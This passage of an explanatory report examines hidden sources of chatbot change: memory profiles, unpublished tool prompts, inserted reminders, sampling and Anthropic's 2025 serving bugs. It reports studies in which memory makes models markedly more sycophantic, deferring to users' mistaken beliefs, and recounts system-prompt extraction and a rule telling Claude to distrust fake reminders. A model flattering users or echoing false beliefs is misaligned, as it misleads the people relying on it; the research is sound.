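The higher error rates also got less attention than the new tone. Tom's Guide, citing the release notes, reported the change in tone but did not mention the error rates. A free user who asks ChatGPT about a medicine is unlikely to look for an addendum to a system card. It would have been most useful to her if the release note had said plainly that replies were now shorter and somewhat more often wrong.

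### How much a provider can describe in advance

The Luna addendum shows that a provider can run the same questions through the old and new weights before a launch and publish the differences, including unflattering ones. OpenAI already runs such evaluations to decide whether to launch, so publishing the results takes little extra work, though it may embarrass the company.

The same practice would not have warned anyone in April 2025. OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy, and a table of its results would have looked mostly good. An evaluation can reveal only the kinds of change that someone thought to measure. The testers' unease was the best evidence available before launch, and OpenAI could have shared it, even in a sentence as loose as "some of our testers find the tone slightly off", so that users would at least have known to watch for changes in tone.

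Some effects are too rare for a trial to catch. Suppose an update causes serious trouble for one user in 10,000. A trial with 10,000 people would find one case on average, and often none, and OpenAI would struggle to distinguish a single case from the odd conversations that happen anyway. The same rate would affect 50,000 of 500 million weekly users. In its second account of the sycophancy update, OpenAI conceded that its evaluations would not catch everything and that real use helps it find subtler problems. This is true, but it was a poor excuse in April, when the flattery was so common that the company recognized it within two days of the full rollout.

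A release note written on launch day will therefore always be incomplete, and a provider would have to amend the note as it learned more. OpenAI amends its system cards, as with Astra's HealthBench figures, but it has been less careful with its release notes. More than a year after the sycophancy update, the entry for 25 April 2025 still described that version of GPT-4o as "better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes", and readers had to look at the next entry to learn that OpenAI had withdrawn it.

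## From April 2025: memory and personalization

On 10 April 2025, two weeks before the sycophancy update, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT draw on everything a paying subscriber had discussed with it. Unlike a weight refresh, which gives everyone the same new model, memory affects how the chatbot treats each user individually.

The model itself keeps nothing between conversations, so the software has to put the stored information into its input again each time.

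### How stored information reaches the model

Custom instructions are the simplest form of personalization. Users write a note in the settings about themselves and the kind of replies they want, and the software adds it to their conversations. A personality chosen from a menu probably works much the same way, except that the provider writes the text.

Saved facts are short notes that the model writes during a conversation. Willison (2024) found that OpenAI had built this feature by adding a tool called "bio" to ChatGPT's system prompt. The model sends the tool a sentence to save, which then appears in the input of later conversations. Users can also ask the model to save something. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them without being asked.

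Automatic summaries cover material that nobody chose to save. In May 2025 Johann Rehberger got ChatGPT to print the profile it had received about him, as he described in *How ChatGPT Remembers You* on Embrace The Red. The profile had sections on his preferred style of response, topics from past conversations, "Helpful User Insights" and recent chats. According to Willison, the software inserts this summary whenever the user starts a new chat.

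Retrieval leaves old conversations in storage until they seem relevant. If a user asks Claude what they decided about a project last month, the model calls a search tool, and the software adds the matching passages to the current conversation. Retrieved text can therefore appear at any point, while the other three kinds are usually there from the start.

### From saved notes to automatic updates

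OpenAI began testing saved memories with a small group on 13 February 2024, according to its *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). It launched the feature in April 2024 and had extended it to free users by 5 September. The April 2025 change went to Plus and Pro subscribers first. From 3 June, free users got a lighter version based on their recent conversations.

OpenAI started replacing this arrangement for Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States on 4 June 2026, the date given in Thurrott's *OpenAI is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works*. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that combines many conversations into one profile and keeps it current. After a trip, for example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". The model's input can now change while the user is away.

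Claude became able to search past chats in August 2025, according to BGR's *Claude AI Can Now Search And Reference Past Conversations*. Anthropic introduced a memory summary for teams in September, and all users had memory by March 2026, according to Glennon's *Claude Has a Memory. Here’s How to Use It*. Anthropic's software rewrote the memory summary every 24 hours. By the end of August 2026, the company had moved most users to a new system in which Claude saves short files on individual topics during the conversation.

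Google's Gemini also carries information between conversations. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's November 2024 release notes for this feature. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) notes that Gemini can also use a person's entire web search history.

### One question, two inputs

Suppose two people ask ChatGPT the same question on the same afternoon: "I skipped my sister's graduation dinner to train for a race. Was I wrong?" The profiles below are invented, but their order roughly follows Manthan Gupta's unofficial reconstruction of ChatGPT's input, which deepakness summarizes in *How ChatGPT stores memories about you*.

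| Part of the input | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standard text | The same standard text |
| Custom instructions | None | "Be warm and encouraging" |
| Saved facts | Teaches in a primary school; is vegetarian | Is training for her first marathon |
| Summary of past chats | Mostly asks for lesson plans and recipes | Often says her family doesn't take her running seriously |
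| New message | The question | The same question |

Before the model reads the second user's question, it reads her side of a family quarrel and an instruction to be encouraging. It may well give her a gentler answer, even though the weights and system prompt are the same.

A published system prompt would contain only the standard text in the first row. A more complete publication could also include the provider's instructions for using memory and mark where the software inserts it. It could not include the profiles, which are private and different for every user, so any record of them would have to be shown to each user individually.

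### Does memory make chatbots more sycophantic?

In May 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but said it had no evidence of a broad effect. This was not very reassuring, because OpenAI had not been testing for sycophancy before launches.

Jain and colleagues studied the question using real conversations from 38 students at American colleges, who used a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks and sent it an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from posts on a Reddit forum, where readers had judged each poster to be in the wrong. They compared each model's answers when it had no context, a student's full conversations, or a memory profile that they had generated from those conversations.

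A reply counted as sycophantic only if it did not even suggest that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o judged the replies, and in a check of 300 it agreed with the majority of human annotators 81.5% of the time. The changes below are in percentage points:

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
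| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

In three of the models, a profile drawn from the conversations had a much larger effect on sycophancy than the conversations themselves. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the user. Some of the increase had nothing to do with the user, since sycophancy also rose by 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout when the researchers supplied unrelated conversations of similar length.

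The students also rated, on a four-point scale, how similar the model's explanations of American political issues were to their own views. The model wrote these explanations with and without access to the students' past conversations. Access alone did not make the explanations more similar to a student's views. But explanations scored a quarter to half a point higher when the model had inferred the student's politics very accurately than when it had inferred nothing.

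Jain and colleagues had to build their own memory profiles because companies do not offer their apps' memory features through the API. Their results show that such a profile can greatly increase sycophancy in some models, but the increase in the ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini apps could be larger or smaller.

Pulipaka and colleagues got much worse results from a harsher test. They put invented memories into the system prompts of 18 models and asked questions that called for an objective answer. A model failed a sycophancy question if at least one of its three replies deferred to the user's stored beliefs. The median failure rate on these questions was 97.8%, and the lowest was 59%, for GPT-5.2. The researchers consider the scenarios close to real use, but they used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that provoked failures, so 97.8% is a poor estimate of how often memory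 distorts an ordinary chat.

The same test included questions for which most of the stored facts were irrelevant. The irrelevant facts distorted the median model's answers 53% of the time. When the researchers randomly swapped the memories among the questions, these failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12, so the specific content of the memories caused most of them.

### A growing profile or a new memory system

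If ChatGPT becomes more flattering over a few months, the user may have contributed by telling it more about herself, or OpenAI may have changed how ChatGPT builds or uses her profile. She would notice the same thing in either case.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, isolated the provider's effect by passing identical conversations through three commercial memory systems. In each invented conversation, a user expressed a mistaken belief. The researchers later asked a multiple-choice question on the subject and counted how often models that had answered correctly without context switched to the user's wrong answer.

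On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it could read the whole conversation. It switched 18.1% of the time with memories from a system called Zep, 34.3% with MemOS, and 41.2% with Mem0. A company that replaced Zep with Mem0 could therefore have more than doubled this kind of sycophancy without any change in what users typed. On science questions, the rate rose much less, from 1.1% to at most 3.7%.

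The difference came largely from what each system stored. Mem0 tended to store the user's claim and discard the chatbot's objection. With Mem0's memories, models switched about equally often whether the chatbot in the earlier conversation had supported the mistake (43.7%) or criticized it (42.1%). If the user had accepted the correction, the rate fell to 6.9%, because Mem0 stored the user's retraction.

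When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's notes with a summary of both sides of the conversation, the rate fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and the models did slightly better on a separate test of recall. Adding a warning to the prompt that memories might be just opinions lowered the rate only to 26.5%. The researchers, who work for the AI vendor Writer, tested these fixes only on Mem0. They caution that summaries may work less well as conversations accumulate and contradict one another.

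Changing one number in a chatbot's memory software can make the chatbot noticeably less sycophantic but more forgetful. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a filter that passes a memory to the model only if it is similar enough to the user's question. Raising the similarity threshold from 0 to 60% cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but it also raised the rate at which the models failed to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%.

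OpenAI evaluated its June 2026 memory system on whether ChatGPT recalled facts, followed preferences and kept up with the passage of time. A memory system could improve on all three and still make the model agree with people more. OpenAI did not report a test for that in its announcement.

Anthropic's switch to topic files shows how a provider can change a user's stored information directly. In its help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Anthropic told users who thought Claude had forgotten something in the move to export their old memory by 9 September 2026 and paste the missing part back in. Under the old system, deleting a conversation also removed it from the summary, but now the related memories remain until the user deletes them separately.

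Anthropic announced the new system in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* and said there that Claude does not store health and other sensitive topics by default. A user who wants Claude to consider their kidney trouble in every conversation has to turn on a setting first.

### What users can inspect

Claude users can open a list of topics in the settings and read, edit or delete each file. Anthropic says the list contains everything Claude remembers. When Claude searches old chats, the search appears in the conversation, with links to the chats it used.

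ChatGPT's memory summary is less complete. OpenAI calls it a "high-level view" in the help page *Memory in ChatGPT* and says it can omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for the summary or drawn from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. A "Sources" list below some replies identifies past chats, files or emails that contributed to them, but OpenAI warns that this list may also be incomplete. OpenAI can still use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations when memory is off.

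Users can't reliably fill the gaps by asking the chatbot what it remembers. When Rehberger had ChatGPT print its list of saved facts, it sometimes added items from other parts of the profile. *OP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for personalized chatbots, has a separate sycophancy category for models that confirm memories they do not have.

Neither company's help page includes the instructions that determine what the software stores or how the model should use it. Users can still check whether personalization affects a particular answer by asking the same question several times in an unpersonalized chat and several times in a normal new chat, then comparing the replies. ChatGPT's temporary chats have an "Unpersonalized" option, and Claude's incognito chats do not use memory.

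If only the personalized answers have changed since last month, memory is a likely cause. To find out whether the user's profile or the provider's system changed, the user would also need a copy of the profile from last month. Claude users can export their profiles. ChatGPT users can copy their memory summaries, but the copy will lack anything the summary left out.

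## From May 2025: tool definitions and instructions inserted during a conversation

Memory adds text about the user to a chatbot's input. Providers also add text of their own that doesn't appear in their published prompts, some before the conversation starts and some partway through.

### How a tool definition becomes a set of rules

A language model cannot search the web by itself. It can write a request in an agreed format, and the surrounding software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. To write the request, the model needs information about the tool and how to call it. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reproduces a minimal example, in which the standing text states that the chatbot has a browser tool and can type "search()" to use it.

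In practice, a provider also has to tell the model when to search, how often, and what to do with the results. The definition in that example is part of the system message, which the model should obey over anything the user writes. The model reads the whole system message as one text, so a rule written for the search tool can affect replies that involve no search.

In May 2025 Willison compared the prompt Anthropic had published for Claude 4 with a fuller copy a user had extracted from the model. The published text dealt mostly with Claude's tone, safety rules and knowledge of Anthropic's products. The extracted copy continued with instructions for tools, including 6,471 tokens on web search.

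The search instructions limited Claude to one quotation of fewer than 15 words per reply and banned song lyrics "in ANY form". In one of the examples, a parent asks for the first verse of "Let It Go" for a daughter's birthday party, and Claude offers to write an original ice princess poem instead. The published prompt at the time contained no rule about lyrics. A version of the ban had existed in unpublished tool text more than a year before Anthropic added one to the published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 in 2026, where it looked like a new policy.

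A mistake in a tool definition can also give the model wrong information about what it can do. The extracted text listed certain code libraries as the only ones that would work in Claude's small web apps. Willison knew this was wrong because he had used another one.

Earlier that month, Breunig had counted 16,739 words in an extracted Claude prompt and found that tool definitions were its largest component. The prompt for OpenAI's o4-mini in ChatGPT had 2,218 words. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, later compared five of Anthropic's published prompts with extracted copies for the same models:

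| Model | Published prompt, words | Extracted prompt, words | Published text found word for word in the extracted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% |

On average, the extracted prompts were 6.6 times as long as the published ones. Safety rules made up about 35% of the published text but only 9% of the extracted text, while tool instructions made up 17% of the published text and 57% of the extracted text. The extracted prompts still contained more safety text, roughly 1,800 words compared with 1,100. These shares are approximate, because the sorting program's results matched a check for only 35 of 48 passages.

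Willison asked Anthropic in 2025 to publish its tool prompts, but it still publishes only the core prompt. For *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison had to ask Claude which tools it had in April 2026. It listed 23, including tools for recipes and sports data.

The published text sometimes shows how much a tool can matter. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a prompt dated 9 November 2026, includes rules for questions about over-the-counter medicine for a child. If web search is available, Claude should find the product's label and report the dose for the child's age and weight. Otherwise, Claude should refer the parent to the label, a pharmacist or the child's doctor, and should not give a dose from memory. Two parents who ask the same model the same question can therefore get different answers, one with a dose and one without, depending on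 whether web search is turned on.

### Text added after the conversation has begun

Something in the conversation usually triggers an inserted instruction. In its prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, dated 16 April 2026, Anthropic told the model that it might receive reminders when a classifier had flagged the person's message or "some other condition" had been met. Anthropic named six reminders, five of them about images, cybersecurity, ethics, intellectual property and long conversations, and the sixth a "system warning" that it did not explain.

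A provider could make the same change by editing the system prompt, but this would take more computation. The software saves the results of processing earlier text and reuses them for the next reply, which works only while that text stays the same. If the provider edited the system prompt, which is at the top, the model would have to process the entire conversation again, but if it added a paragraph at the end, the saved results could still be reused.

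Anthropic adds the long conversation reminder to the end of the user's message. Chat models rely on hidden markers to distinguish who wrote what, and the reminder falls inside the part marked as the user's, so the model may treat it as something the user wrote. For example, if someone shares a poem and the reminder includes an instruction to give critical feedback without flattery, the model could, without other clues, interpret it as the poet's request for harsh criticism.

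Tags around a reminder help Claude recognize it as Anthropic's, but users can type tags too. In the published prompt, Anthropic warns Claude that a user might add text and attribute it to the company. Anthropic also promises never to send a reminder that reduces Claude's restrictions, so Claude can distrust any reminder that does. Claude can't use this rule to detect a fake reminder to be more cautious, though such a fake is less dangerous.

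Claude Opus 4.8 accepts system messages in the middle of an API conversation, as Willison noted, so developers can now add an instruction without putting it in the user's message. Anthropic has since begun testing system messages that apply to a single turn and are then removed from the model's input. The November prompt for Claude's own apps still describes the long conversation reminder as text appended to the user's message.

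### The long conversation reminder

Users noticed this reminder in 2025 and posted copies of its text. Anthropic's published prompts name the reminder but do not include the text. According to these copies, Claude was to avoid flattery, emojis and role-play gestures, and to point out errors in dubious theories instead of validating them. It was also to watch for signs of mania, psychosis, dissociation or "loss of attachment with reality", raise any concerns openly, and consider suggesting professional help. During role-play, Claude was to break character if the person's wellbeing required it.

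The copies are probably close to the real text. They repeat whole sentences from the official Claude 4 prompt, including its ban on opening a reply with praise. Someone could have copied those sentences into a fake, but Anthropic has since confirmed the reminder's name and placement.

Many of these rules would attract little attention at the start of a chat, but when they arrive after hours of friendly conversation, they can make Claude seem to turn against the user. In *The Long Conversation Problem*, an opinion piece in UX Magazine, Fitzgerald complained that the reminder changed Claude from a collaborative partner into a "hostile critic".

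Codependent AI's *The Truth About Long Conversation Reminders* gives a more detailed account. Its co-founder Mary Vale, who maintains a long-running companion character on Claude, described a 3 a.m. conversation in September 2025 in which Claude abandoned the character, treated her attachment to it as a possible delusion and suggested professional help. When she explained six hours later how she used the character, Claude apologized and resumed the role.

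In October, by the same account, Claude told her about another inserted instruction, which described her as possibly malicious, and refused to follow it. If so, Claude sometimes followed inserted text and sometimes openly objected to it. But a model can invent an instruction it claims to have received, so the October episode is weaker evidence than the change of tone in September.

Vale's account is partisan, and she wrote part of it in the voice of her chatbot character. Even if she describes the September conversation accurately, the reminder may not have caused what happened. In its core prompts, Anthropic has also told Claude to watch for the same symptoms, and a model can respond that way without a reminder. To separate these causes, someone would have to continue the same conversation several times with the reminder and several times without it, and Vale reports no such test.

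Users petitioned Anthropic to remove the reminder. Codependent AI repeats a second-hand claim that the company softened it in late 2025. The six names in the April 2026 prompt were still there in November, when Anthropic described the long conversation reminder as helping Claude "keep its instructions over long conversations". Users can now learn that a reminder may have affected a reply, but not whether Claude received one or what it contained.

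The November prompt also has advice on raising mental health concerns. Claude should avoid going back over the conversation or its own earlier behavior, and it can validate a person's emotions without validating false beliefs. Neither point was in the April prompt, which was for a different model. Anthropic does not say whether users' complaints led to the change.

### Reasons for inserting instructions, and objections

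Anthropic says it repeats instructions because models lose track of them in long conversations. A rule against flattery may be hundreds of messages back by the time a user asks whether to quit his job, and repeating the rule puts it next to the question.

Some risks also appear only partway through a conversation. A person may start with an ordinary idea about physics and gradually come to believe that the chatbot has chosen him to reveal it. In the November prompt, Anthropic similarly tells Claude to judge everything a conversation has produced about weapons, since each step toward a weapon design can look minor. A system prompt written before the conversation can only describe these dangers in general, while a classifier can react to what someone has said.

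Conversation length alone is a much poorer trigger for a warning about psychosis. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, a figure cited in *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026). Even if such signs were ten times as common among people who have very long conversations, more than 99 in 100 of them would not show any. A reminder triggered by length would still instruct Claude to look for symptoms in all of them, and even with a low rate of false alarms, Claude would suspect symptoms in more healthy people than ill ones.

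Users also have no good way to find out why the tone changed. Anthropic displays a notice when Claude ends a conversation, but Vale saw nothing in her chat when a reminder arrived. Neumann and colleagues argue that people may blame the model for behavior that comes from a prompt. The 109 people they surveyed overwhelmingly wanted more transparency about system prompts.

Fitzgerald, by contrast, complained that users could see the system monitoring them, and argued that safety measures should stay invisible. That might spare people the insult of reading that Claude had been told to check them for delusions. But if a provider used invisible text as a safeguard, users would have even less chance of understanding why an answer had changed.

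Publishing the reminders would not explain every odd habit. Fortune's *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (May 2026) reported that nobody, including Anthropic, seemed to fully understand why Claude kept telling users to sleep. One outside expert suggested that a nearly full context window might make the model more likely to wrap up the conversation. If all the reminders had been published, users could at least have checked whether any of them mentioned sleep.

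### Text that OpenAI adds

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also adds text to conversations. Since April 2026, users have been able to set a goal that Codex keeps working toward until it judges the goal complete or reaches a token limit. Willison, in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, found that this feature works mainly through two prompts that the software inserts at the end of a turn. Because OpenAI publishes the code, anyone can read both prompts, as well as an instruction not to mention goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they are clearly relevant.

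OpenAI was less open about GPT-5 in the API, where it evidently inserted its own text before the developer's instructions. In August 2025 Willison asked the model for the current date and got the right answer, which could not have come from its training. When he added a system prompt telling it to speak French, it still gave the date, in French.

Another user, Tommy Hughes, extracted what appeared to be the rest of this text. It set the default answer length to 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. Willison thought the copy was probably accurate but could not confirm it. If it is accurate, OpenAI could make every GPT-5 answer a little longer by changing one digit, without changing the weights used by developers who had chosen a dated snapshot.

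### How far to trust an extracted prompt

People obtain most extracted prompts by getting the model to print its own input. The model may print it exactly, leave out passages, paraphrase or make things up. One check is to ask in several ways and compare the results. When Willison did this for ChatGPT's study mode in July 2025, he got the same text each time and concluded that he probably had the real prompt.

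Even when repeated attempts produce the same text, that does not prove the text is the real prompt. That same month, a user appeared to have extracted the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive model at the time. Willison pointed out that the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search and printed that, in which case repeating the question could have produced the same wrong text every time. Earlier attempts may have failed because the app could not display the tags in the prompt, although the model had seemed to be refusing.

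Comparing the extracted copy with an official text is a better test. Patsakis and colleagues counted how many of the five-word sequences in each published prompt also appeared in the extracted copy. This measure is strict, because changing one word can stop five sequences from matching. The 76% match for Opus 4.7 could result from changing as few as 1 word in 20. The 38% match for Sonnet 4.6 means that at least 1 word in 8 differs or a large block of text is missing. Even that copy might accurately reproduce the prompt in use, because Anthropic uses unpublished versions of its core prompt in many chats.

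The test covers only the text that Anthropic has published, so it cannot confirm the other 17,000 or so words in a typical extracted copy. But if a model reproduces the published part almost perfectly, the tool instructions around it are probably genuine too.

Outsiders can avoid relying on the model's account of its prompt when the software runs on their own computers. Willison obtained the prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, by intercepting what the program sent. Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts* (2026), a collection maintained by a software company, tracks prompt changes across 157 versions and lists about 40 reminders that the program can insert. Anthropic assembles the final input for the Claude chat apps on its own servers, so users of those apps still have to ask the model what it received.

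## August 2025 to April 2026: sampling, serving and reasoning-effort settings

A chatbot's replies can change even if the provider doesn't change the model's weights or input. They also depend on the machines that run the model, the software that turns its scores into text, and how much the provider has the model think before it answers. In August and September 2025, faults in these systems made Claude worse for some users. In March and April 2026, Claude Code got worse after Anthropic lowered a thinking setting and made two other changes. Anthropic published a detailed account each time.

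### How the software picks each token

The software converts the model's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. If s is a token's score and T is the temperature, the formula is:

probability of token i = exp(sᵢ / T) ÷ [exp(s₁ / T) + exp(s₂ / T) + exp(s₃ / T) + …]

Each token's probability is therefore proportional to exp(score/T), and the division only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are just three possible tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0:

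| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |

At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score. Lower temperatures make replies more predictable, but not necessarily more accurate. If the highest-scoring token is wrong, a lower temperature makes the model choose it more often.

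A real model chooses among many thousands of tokens, most of which would be nonsense in any given place. Even if the nonsense tokens had a combined probability of only 0.1% at each step, a 1,000-token reply would have a 63% chance of containing at least one. Providers therefore discard unlikely tokens before picking. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their total probability reaches a threshold.

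With a top-p threshold of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the software would keep the first two tokens in the example, which total 91%, and discard the third. The chances of the remaining two would rise to 73% and 27%. Top-k with k set to 2 would do the same here, but the number of tokens top-p keeps varies with the context. It might keep a single token after "The capital of France is" and hundreds at the start of a story.

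In a chat app, the provider could change any of these numbers without altering a word of its published prompt.

### Rounding, quantization and other people's requests

A provider can make a model cheaper to run through quantization, which means storing its weights less precisely. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but 50 gigabytes at 4 bits. Four bits allow only 16 values, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest one. The effect can range from unnoticeable to severe, depending on how few bits the provider uses and how carefully it chooses the values. Quantization needs no new training, so a provider might not consider the result a new model. Users who think a provider is quietly cutting costs sometimes suspect quantization, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has named it as a cause of the problems described below.

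Rounding can also change a reply without quantization. A computer that keeps only three significant digits can get different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4, depending on the order in which it adds them. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then loses the second 4 the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008 after adding 1,000 and rounds that up to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still matters. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, includes a test in which a program added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

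The order in which a chip adds numbers varies with how many requests the server is handling. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the software divides long sums among the chip's cores differently depending on the size of the batch. A request sent at a busy moment can therefore produce slightly different numbers from the same request sent at a quiet one, although nothing in the other users' messages leaks into the reply. People often attribute the variation to cores working in parallel and finishing at unpredictable times, but when Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, the result was identical every time.

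The difference usually has no visible effect. But if two tokens are almost tied, it can reverse their order, and the rest of the reply continues from a different word. The same question can therefore get two different answers even at a temperature of zero.

Engineers can prevent this by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, also called *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, summarizes one test in which the modified software gave the same reply every time. It took 42 seconds for a job that had taken 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) repeats the batch-size explanation and describes adding a similar method to SGLang, the group's software for running models.

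This kind of noise should not make answers worse on average, so it can't explain a decline that lasts for weeks.

Hardware is another source of variation. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and each needs its own version of the software. Anthropic aims for the same quality on all of them, but a mistake in one version can affect only the users whose requests run on that type of chip.

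### Three bugs in Claude's servers

Early in August 2025 some users began to complain that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on 17 September, traced the complaints to three bugs that had overlapped:

| Bug | Started | Models affected | Share of requests | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Fix deployed 4 September, fully in place on Anthropic's own platform by 16 September |
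| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published | 28 August for the Opus models, 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
| Faulty top-k | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3 and possibly some Sonnet 4 | Not published | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The misrouted requests went to servers set up for a coming version of Sonnet 4 with a context window of one million tokens. Few requests were misrouted at first, but on 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers misrouted many more, and the share peaked on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. The routing was also "sticky", so once a request had reached the wrong server, the follow-up messages probably went there too, and one programmer could have repeated problems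 while a colleague using the same model noticed none.

Misrouting was less common for customers who reached Claude through other companies. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

Anthropic did not explain why the long-context servers gave worse answers. Kellogg (2025) presumed in *Anthropic full postmortem* that the servers ran a differently trained model. If so, the bug went beyond serving, because some people who asked for Sonnet 4 got different weights under the same name.

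The corrupted output came from a misconfiguration on the TPU servers. A performance optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A reply to an English question could have a Thai greeting in the middle, and generated code could contain obvious syntax errors.

The third bug took the longest to understand. Claude is too large for a single chip, so the probabilities for the next token are spread over dozens of chips and take time to sort. Anthropic had been using an approximate version of top-k, which is faster and was supposed to make mistakes only about very unlikely tokens. For some batch sizes and model configurations, it gave completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token. In the earlier example, the software would then choose between the tokens with scores of 1 and 0, although the model had given the missing token a 67% chance.

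A workaround for a different bug had been hiding this one. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers discovered that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token at a temperature of zero. Some steps stored probabilities as 16-bit numbers, which keep only two or three significant digits, while others used 32 bits. Probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4005 are different at 32 bits but both become about 0.400 at 16, so the steps could rank different tokens first and the most likely one could be dropped. The engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 when they rewrote the code to fix the cause. The fault in the approximate top-k then started to affect users.

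The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which calculations ran before or after it and whether the engineers had turned on their debugging tools. The engineers eventually switched to an exact top-k, which was slightly slower. The fix also slightly changed Claude's output. Anthropic warned that the software might now include or exclude different tokens near the top-p threshold, and that a few developers might want to adjust their settings.

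### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed the bugs

Before releasing a change, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers do spot checks, and tries the change on a small group of users. These checks missed the three bugs. Anthropic says one reason is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a stray token may not make its answer wrong.

Benchmark scores are also noisy. If Claude normally answers 80% of the questions on a 500-question test correctly, chance alone typically moves its score by about 1.8 points. Misrouting that ruined 0.8% of its answers would have lowered the score by at most 0.8 points. A test sent directly to a correctly configured server would not have encountered the misrouting. Anthropic promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users and to develop tests that better distinguish working from broken software.

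Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the investigation, because they limit engineers' access to conversations that users have not reported. The reports were contradictory. Some people saw foreign characters, others saw generally weaker answers, and many saw no problem. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which had seemed harmless.

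Users could follow part of the investigation on Anthropic's status page. In an incident report there, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic announced on 12 September that it had identified the causes, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared. In *17th September 2025*, Willison (2025) welcomed the detail of the postmortem that followed but thought the episode had damaged Anthropic's reputation for reliability. Kellogg also appreciated the detail but felt it was only the minimum level of transparency and that Anthropic owed users more.

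Dated snapshots gave developers no protection from the bugs in token selection, which were in the software that used the weights.

In the postmortem, Anthropic also addressed the popular theory that companies cut quality when they are busy. "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load," it wrote. The bugs are consistent with this. Anthropic's load balancing did make many answers worse on 31 August, but by accident, and inserting Thai greetings into answers is unlikely to have been a way to save money. Outsiders can't verify the word "never" from a description of three bugs, and the statement does not cover a permanent change made for all users at all hours.

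### Reasoning effort as a point on a curve

Models tend to do better on hard problems when they write more reasoning before answering, but the extra tokens take time and computing power and use up a subscriber's allowance faster.

Plotting quality against time or cost typically gives a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. In an invented example, a model might solve 60% of a set of programming problems in 10 seconds each, 70% in 30 seconds and 73% in 90 seconds. The best point on the curve depends on what the user is doing. Someone renaming a file would give up the last 3 percentage points to save a minute, but someone looking for a bug in payment software would not.

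Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the company picks several points on the curve for each model and offers them as effort levels. The company then chooses one as the default for a product such as Claude Code, which sends that level to the API with each request. Users can pick another level, but most don't.

A provider can make most users' answers faster but slightly worse by lowering the default reasoning-effort setting, as Anthropic did in March 2026. It can also keep a setting's name and change how much thinking that setting allows, as OpenAI did in January 2026.

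### Claude Code in March and April 2026

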